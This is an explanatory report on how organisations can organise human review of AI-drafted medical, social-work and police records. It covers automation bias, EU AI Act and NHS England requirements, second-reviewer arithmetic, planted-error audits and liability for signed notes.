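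The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and what they think a "human in the loop" means. Two people using the same software could therefore check their drafts very differently, as clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, seem to have done. Information for Practice adds that social workers have this responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance.

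Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?*, published for the institute, that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poor review could have serious consequences. Parker calls for regulation, testing and guidance. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that local authorities' evaluations have concentrated on efficiency instead of the effects on people who receive care, and that the institute describes current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". An evaluation that measured only the hours saved would favour social workers who saved drafts without reading them.

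## How should human review of safety-critical records be organised?

Laws and official guidance usually require a person to oversee an AI's output. They rarely specify how much time the reviewer must have or what share of errors the reviewer must catch, so organisations have to set these standards themselves.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

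Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak protection against it. In Skitka's experiment, telling people in training that they must verify the aid's instructions made no detectable difference. The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

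The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Neither this duty nor Article 14 mentions time or caseload, though a court might decide that support includes enough time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the product rules, an AI scribe will count as high-risk only if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

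The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations now only have to take measures that support their staff in understanding AI well enough, whereas before they had to ensure that staff did.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires users to approve every output before anything further is done with it. It lists automation bias as a risk to mitigate. It also expects organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

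NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record (reported in Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, April 2026). Users must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". NHS England sets no minimum review time, so a clinic could meet a deadline for prompt review while giving its clinicians only 30 seconds per note.

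### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safer. An agency can then adopt a faulty algorithm, cite the human overseer as a safeguard, and let that person take the blame when something goes wrong.

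Workload is part of the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's remark that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule". In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

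Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification.

Other critics of current policy want to keep human oversight but improve it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that oversight rests on doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and what they can know, but is still a necessary safeguard. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. It proposes designing their role around distrust, much as democracies put checks on officials, for example by requiring overseers to justify their decisions.

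The evidence on AI drafts supports only part of Green's argument. Clinicians in the paediatric trial corrected most of the unsupported additions, so people can do at least part of the job, but they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A clinician reviewing a note also took part in the consultation, whereas an official checking a risk score may never have met the person it describes.

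Green's second point holds whenever an institution overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch, which is easy to do if nobody measures what they miss. For a hospital, the demand for evidence is therefore the most useful part of the proposal. Before relying on review to make an AI scribe safe, a hospital should measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch.

### The arithmetic of a second review

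Suppose that software makes 10,000 entries and 2% of them are wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer who misses 70% of these leaves 140. The hospital then adds a second reviewer. The number of errors left is:

entries × error rate × share the first reviewer misses × share of those that the second also misses

The result depends heavily on the last factor. The table assumes that each review takes one minute per entry.

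| | Errors left | Errors caught at this stage | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 140 | 60 | 2.8 hours |
| Second reviewer, who misses 50% of the remaining errors | 70 | 70 | 2.4 hours |
| Second reviewer, who misses 70% of them | 98 | 42 | 4.0 hours |
| Second reviewer, who misses 90% of them | 126 | 14 | 11.9 hours |

If two reviewers each miss 70% of 200 errors and their misses are unrelated, 98 errors will remain. The actual number is likely to be higher than people tend to assume when they add a second check, because the second reviewer sees only the errors that the first missed, and those are harder than average to catch.

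For example, suppose 140 of the 200 errors are plausible wrong details that any reviewer misses 95% of the time, and 60 are obvious errors that any reviewer misses 10% of the time. Each reviewer working alone would miss 139. Even if neither influences the other, both would miss about 127 errors, so the second reviewer would miss 91% of the errors the first missed.

The paediatric trial suggests a smaller effect of the same kind. Clinicians in that trial missed 20 of the 44 errors, or 45%. If a second clinician reviewed the signed documents and missed each kind of error at the same rate as the first, they would miss about 12 of the remaining 20, or 62%, because most of those errors would be abbreviations.

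Two reviewers can also miss the same errors because they have read the same draft. If the draft gives a dose of 40 milligrams, both may anchor on that figure, and if it omits an allergy, nothing on the screen prompts either of them to look for it. Clinicians with the same training may also share a gap in their knowledge. The first reviewer may read less carefully because someone else will check the record later, and the second because a colleague has already signed it.

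A hospital should therefore compare a second reviewer with other uses of the same time. In the worst case in the table, the second reviewer catches 14 extra errors. Giving the first reviewer two minutes per entry instead of one would catch more if it raised their catch rate from 30% to above 37%. Software with half the error rate would leave 70 errors after a single review, if the reviewer stayed equally alert.

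### Comparing the design options

Most of the evidence for the main ways of organising review comes from experiments or from other kinds of work:

| Option | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowance per record | Fewer patients or longer days | Experiments, and workload data from airports and a software company |
| Review matched to harm | More errors in low-priority entries | Inferred, with some support from real dictated notes |
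| Confirming key facts | Extra time on every record | Inferred from experiments on other tasks |
| Separate checker | Another person's time | Real dictated notes, but inferred for AI drafts |
| Automated checks against the source | False alarms and possibly less careful reading | Tests on recorded or scripted consultations |
| Keeping the draft and final text | Storage and privacy | Used with real records, but any fall in errors is inferred |
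| Audits with planted errors | Staff goodwill, and the risk that a planted error escapes | Simulations |
| No AI draft | Lost time savings | Inferred from simulations and from how review works |

### Time and priorities

Protecting time for review has the broadest support from research. People tended to make less accurate decisions under a countdown, airport screeners with a high workload detected fewer threats in long sessions, and reviewers at the software company commented on a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew. None of these studies tested a fixed time allowance for reviewing medical notes.

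Setting aside time for review could take over an hour of a clinician's day. A clinician with 16 patients a day would need 72 minutes at 4.5 minutes per draft, the average in the simulated consultations covered in *For the record*, but only about 25 minutes at the Swedish clinics' median of 93 seconds. The 47-minute difference is about three times the 16 minutes that scribes saved in the large US study. The real gap is probably smaller, because the Swedish figure leaves out any reading before the first edit.

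A hospital could at least look for notes that were signed too quickly to have been read. At 238 words a minute, a 200-word note takes 50 seconds to read, so a clinician who opens and signs one in ten seconds can't have read all of it. A longer time doesn't show that the clinician read the note, because they may have left it open while doing something else. A required minimum time would encourage clinicians to do that, so review times are more useful for spotting overloaded clinics than for policing individuals.

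Time also can't replace knowledge, as the rule errors in the greenhouse-gas experiment suggest.

Matching review to harm means spending more of the available time on the entries that could do most damage. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 entries are dangerous if wrong, and that the 200 errors are spread evenly, with 20 in this group. A reviewer has 10,000 minutes in total and could spend four minutes on each dangerous entry and 40 seconds on each of the others. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 60% for dangerous entries and falls from 30% to 25% for the rest, the results are:

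| | Dangerous errors left | Other errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute for every entry | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Time matched to harm | 8 | 135 | 143 |

The total number of errors rises slightly, but the number of dangerous errors falls by almost half. A hospital that judged the scheme by the total would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Physicians already seem to prioritise like this to some extent, since those in the dictation study removed a larger share of the clinically significant errors than of the others. But it is hard to decide in advance which entries are dangerous. Drug doses are an obvious choice, but one scribe at Irvine recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own, and a reviewer who skimmed the medical history could have missed it. Some situations also raise the risk. For instance, NHS England suggests that when a scribe has translated a consultation,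 someone who understands the language may need to check the output.

### Confirming doses, allergies and identities

Numbers are a good thing for reviewers to check first. *For the record* describes a test in which transcription software changed an orthodontist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. A reviewer reading quickly might have missed the error, because the sentence would still have been grammatical.

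The review recommends that dentists use a checklist covering items such as the tooth, the side of the mouth, the diagnosis, medication and units. It also suggests identifying each tooth in two ways, for example as "LR6" and as "lower right first permanent molar". If the software transcribes "LR6" as "LL6", the two descriptions will conflict, and a single mistake is unlikely to change both in the same way. The review did not test either measure.

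How people confirm the facts probably matters more than how many boxes they tick. Requiring students to decide on each suggestion separately did little to stop them from accepting everything, but requiring them to write reasons helped. A clinician who sees "Dose: 40 mg. Confirm?" can agree without thinking. If the clinician instead has to enter the dose before seeing the draft, they have to remember it or look it up, and the software can compare the two values.

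A direct question, such as a blank field labelled "Allergies discussed today", can also reveal a missing fact. If answering three such questions takes 30 seconds per note, 10,000 notes take about 83 hours. Clinicians might also start entering "none" by habit, so the questions should cover only facts whose omission could cause serious harm.

Software can check some facts better than people can. Clinicians who copy a note by hand may paste it into the wrong patient's record. A checklist might prevent some of these mistakes, but NHS England's guidance treats integration with the record system as essential, partly because it removes the copying.

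### A separate checker

The best evidence for a separate checker comes from the dictation study, in which transcriptionists removed most of the clinically significant errors before physicians saw the notes. But correcting text was their whole job, and the dictation software made many obvious mistakes. A busy colleague who glances over an AI scribe's fluent draft may catch far fewer errors.

Other results on using a second person are less encouraging. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference in Skitka's experiment, and police supervisors approved AI-assisted reports as often as other reports despite rating them less accurate. In both cases, the second person had little that the first person lacked.

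A second checker needs different information or a different method to catch errors that the first checker missed. They could list the important facts from the recording before seeing the draft, then compare the list with the signed note. This would reduce anchoring and help reveal missing facts, but it could take longer than the consultation, so it makes most sense for a small number of high-risk records. A pharmacist who checks only the medication would cost less and would know things that the clinician may not.

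Patients could be useful checkers because they were at the consultation and know their own history. Healthwatch England found that they often notice errors. They may not recognise a wrong clinical term, though, and some can't or won't read their notes. If they see a note only after it enters the record, someone may already have acted on it.

### Automated checks against the source

Software can compare every note with its transcript without getting tired, but it also misses many errors and raises false alarms. The scribe census reported two versions of an AI checker for missing facts. If 15.4% of 10,000 notes have a missing fact, as in the census, and the rest count as clean, they would give these results:

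| Checker | Notes with a missing fact that it flags, out of 1,540 | Clean notes that it flags, out of 8,460 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter version | 379 | 228 |
| More sensitive version | 568 | 525 |

The more sensitive version finds another 189 faulty notes but also raises 297 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if clinicians can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. Both versions still miss most of the faulty notes, so unflagged notes also need a proper review.

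Clinicians may not carefully check a prescription that the software hasn't flagged. In a prescribing experiment, students missed more unsafe drugs when alert software failed to flag them than when they had no alert software. A test of an automated check should therefore count the errors that clinicians miss when using the software and compare that with the number they miss when working alone.

A checker that relies on the transcript will also miss any error in the transcript, because the note will match it. Comparing two scribes might reveal such an error, but would probably produce far too many alarms. *For the record* cites research in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent between scribes covering the same encounter.

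### Keeping drafts and auditing the review

Keeping the AI's draft lets an organisation check whether its reviewers correct errors, though it doesn't prevent errors directly. An auditor also needs the source, because the draft and the final text alone don't show whether an edit was right or what both texts leave out.

NHS England's guidance allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need these to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its sample wording tells patients the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital that wants to audit its reviewers would have to keep some recordings longer and tell patients that it does.

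Keeping recordings and transcripts of every consultation would be costly and intrusive. Patients have a right to copies of whatever is stored, and a data breach could expose private conversations. Keeping only a random sample, for a fixed period, would reduce both problems. Clinicians shouldn't know in advance which consultations are in the sample, or they might check those records more carefully.

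*For the record* recommends auditing both unedited and edited notes, logging errors that survived review, and checking whether error rates are higher for some groups of patients. The last check matters because speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with non-native speakers, and in one study it also made more with Black patients. An acceptable average error rate could therefore hide a high rate for these groups.

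Random samples give only rough estimates when errors are rare. If 1.4% of signed entries are wrong, an audit of 500 will find about seven errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.9% for the error rate. If 2% of the software's drafts had errors, reviewers could have caught anywhere from none to about two thirds of them.

Planted errors give a better estimate of what reviewers miss, because an organisation can plant enough of them to measure a rate. If it plants 50 and reviewers miss 35, the estimated undercorrection rate is 70%, with an interval of about 56% to 81%. This estimate applies to the group. If ten reviewers each see five planted errors, that is too few to rank them reliably. Planted errors also don't measure how often the software makes mistakes, so an organisation needs both kinds of audit.

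The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, including missing facts. Airport security is a better model than Axon's police software, which plants absurd sentences. Airport screening software inserts realistic images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that they were planted. This also gives screeners regular practice at finding weapons, which they would otherwise almost never see.

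An error planted in a medical record might affect a patient's care. If reviewers miss 70% of the 50 planted errors, they will sign off 35 of them, so the software must reliably remove every error before the note enters the record. Using fictional patients would be safer, though clinicians who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. A convenient time to run the test would be during the pilot of an AI scribe, which NHS England limits to four months, before the organisation has committed to a product.

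Clinicians are likely to resent planted errors if managers use them to punish individuals. The results are more useful for improving the process. If most reviewers miss wrongly expanded abbreviations, for instance, the hospital could stop the scribe from expanding abbreviations.

### When not to use an AI draft

A draft saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing from scratch. For some records, such as the drafted reply about the sick child in Biro's simulation, a proper check involves nearly all the work of writing the text.

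A hospital might reasonably keep drafts that save no time if they improve the record, as they seemed to in the Kyoto trial. The argument for removing them is strongest when they save little time, don't improve the record and could lead a reviewer towards a harmful mistake.

Some organisations already restrict AI drafts. Axon's software blocks AI drafts of reports on felonies and arrests by default, and prosecutors in King County refuse all AI-assisted police narratives. NHS England lets clinicians decide that an AI scribe is inappropriate, for example in a highly sensitive conversation. These rules reflect judgements about risk and aren't evidence that the restrictions reduce errors.

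Writing some records without AI may also help people stay good at reviewing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work that AI now does for them. It is a commentary, not an experiment, and updates Bainbridge's point about fading skills. The concern is greatest for trainees, who may start reviewing AI notes before they have learned to write good ones. A hospital could have them write a share of their notes unaided, though this would use up some of the time that the scribe saves.

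### Who is accountable for a signature

Suppose a clinician has 30 drafts to sign and 45 minutes left in the day. A proper check takes 4.5 minutes, so the clinician can properly check ten. The employer requires a signature on all 30, and one of the other 20 contains a wrong dose that harms a patient.

Under NHS England's guidance, the clinician is accountable for the accuracy of that note. But NHS England warns that liability can default to the NHS trust that runs the hospital, because the trust can't delegate its duty of care to patients. The trust could still take legal action against the supplier. There is little case law on AI products in the NHS, so it is unclear how courts would divide liability.

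*For the record* warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for an AI's failures. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in systems with a human reviewer are often outside that person's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how effective each type of set-up is and avoid "scapegoating" the human.

Removing all responsibility from the clinicians who sign notes would give them less reason to read the tenth one carefully, even when they have plenty of time. Kunz and Le concluded that a lack of accountability was the main reason employees skipped checks.

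A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The clinician decides how to use the time available and should answer for errors that a careful reviewer could have found in that time. The employer sets the caseload, chooses the product and decides whether clinicians can check the recording, so it should answer for errors that get through because proper review was impossible. The supplier should answer for faults it knew about and didn't disclose. Making employers share responsibility would also give them a reason to allow enough time for review, which they lack if the clinician who signs takes all the blame.

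Clinicians also need a practical way to refuse to sign. NHS England suggests ending letters with a statement that the responsible professional has reviewed the content. If the clinician had no time to review it, the statement is false and may persuade the next doctor to trust a wrong dose. The clinician should be able to keep the draft out of the record, marked as unreviewed, and enter a few essential facts by hand. This would create a backlog and leave some records incomplete for a day or two, but managers would see that clinicians were short of time, which they could miss if every draft were signed.
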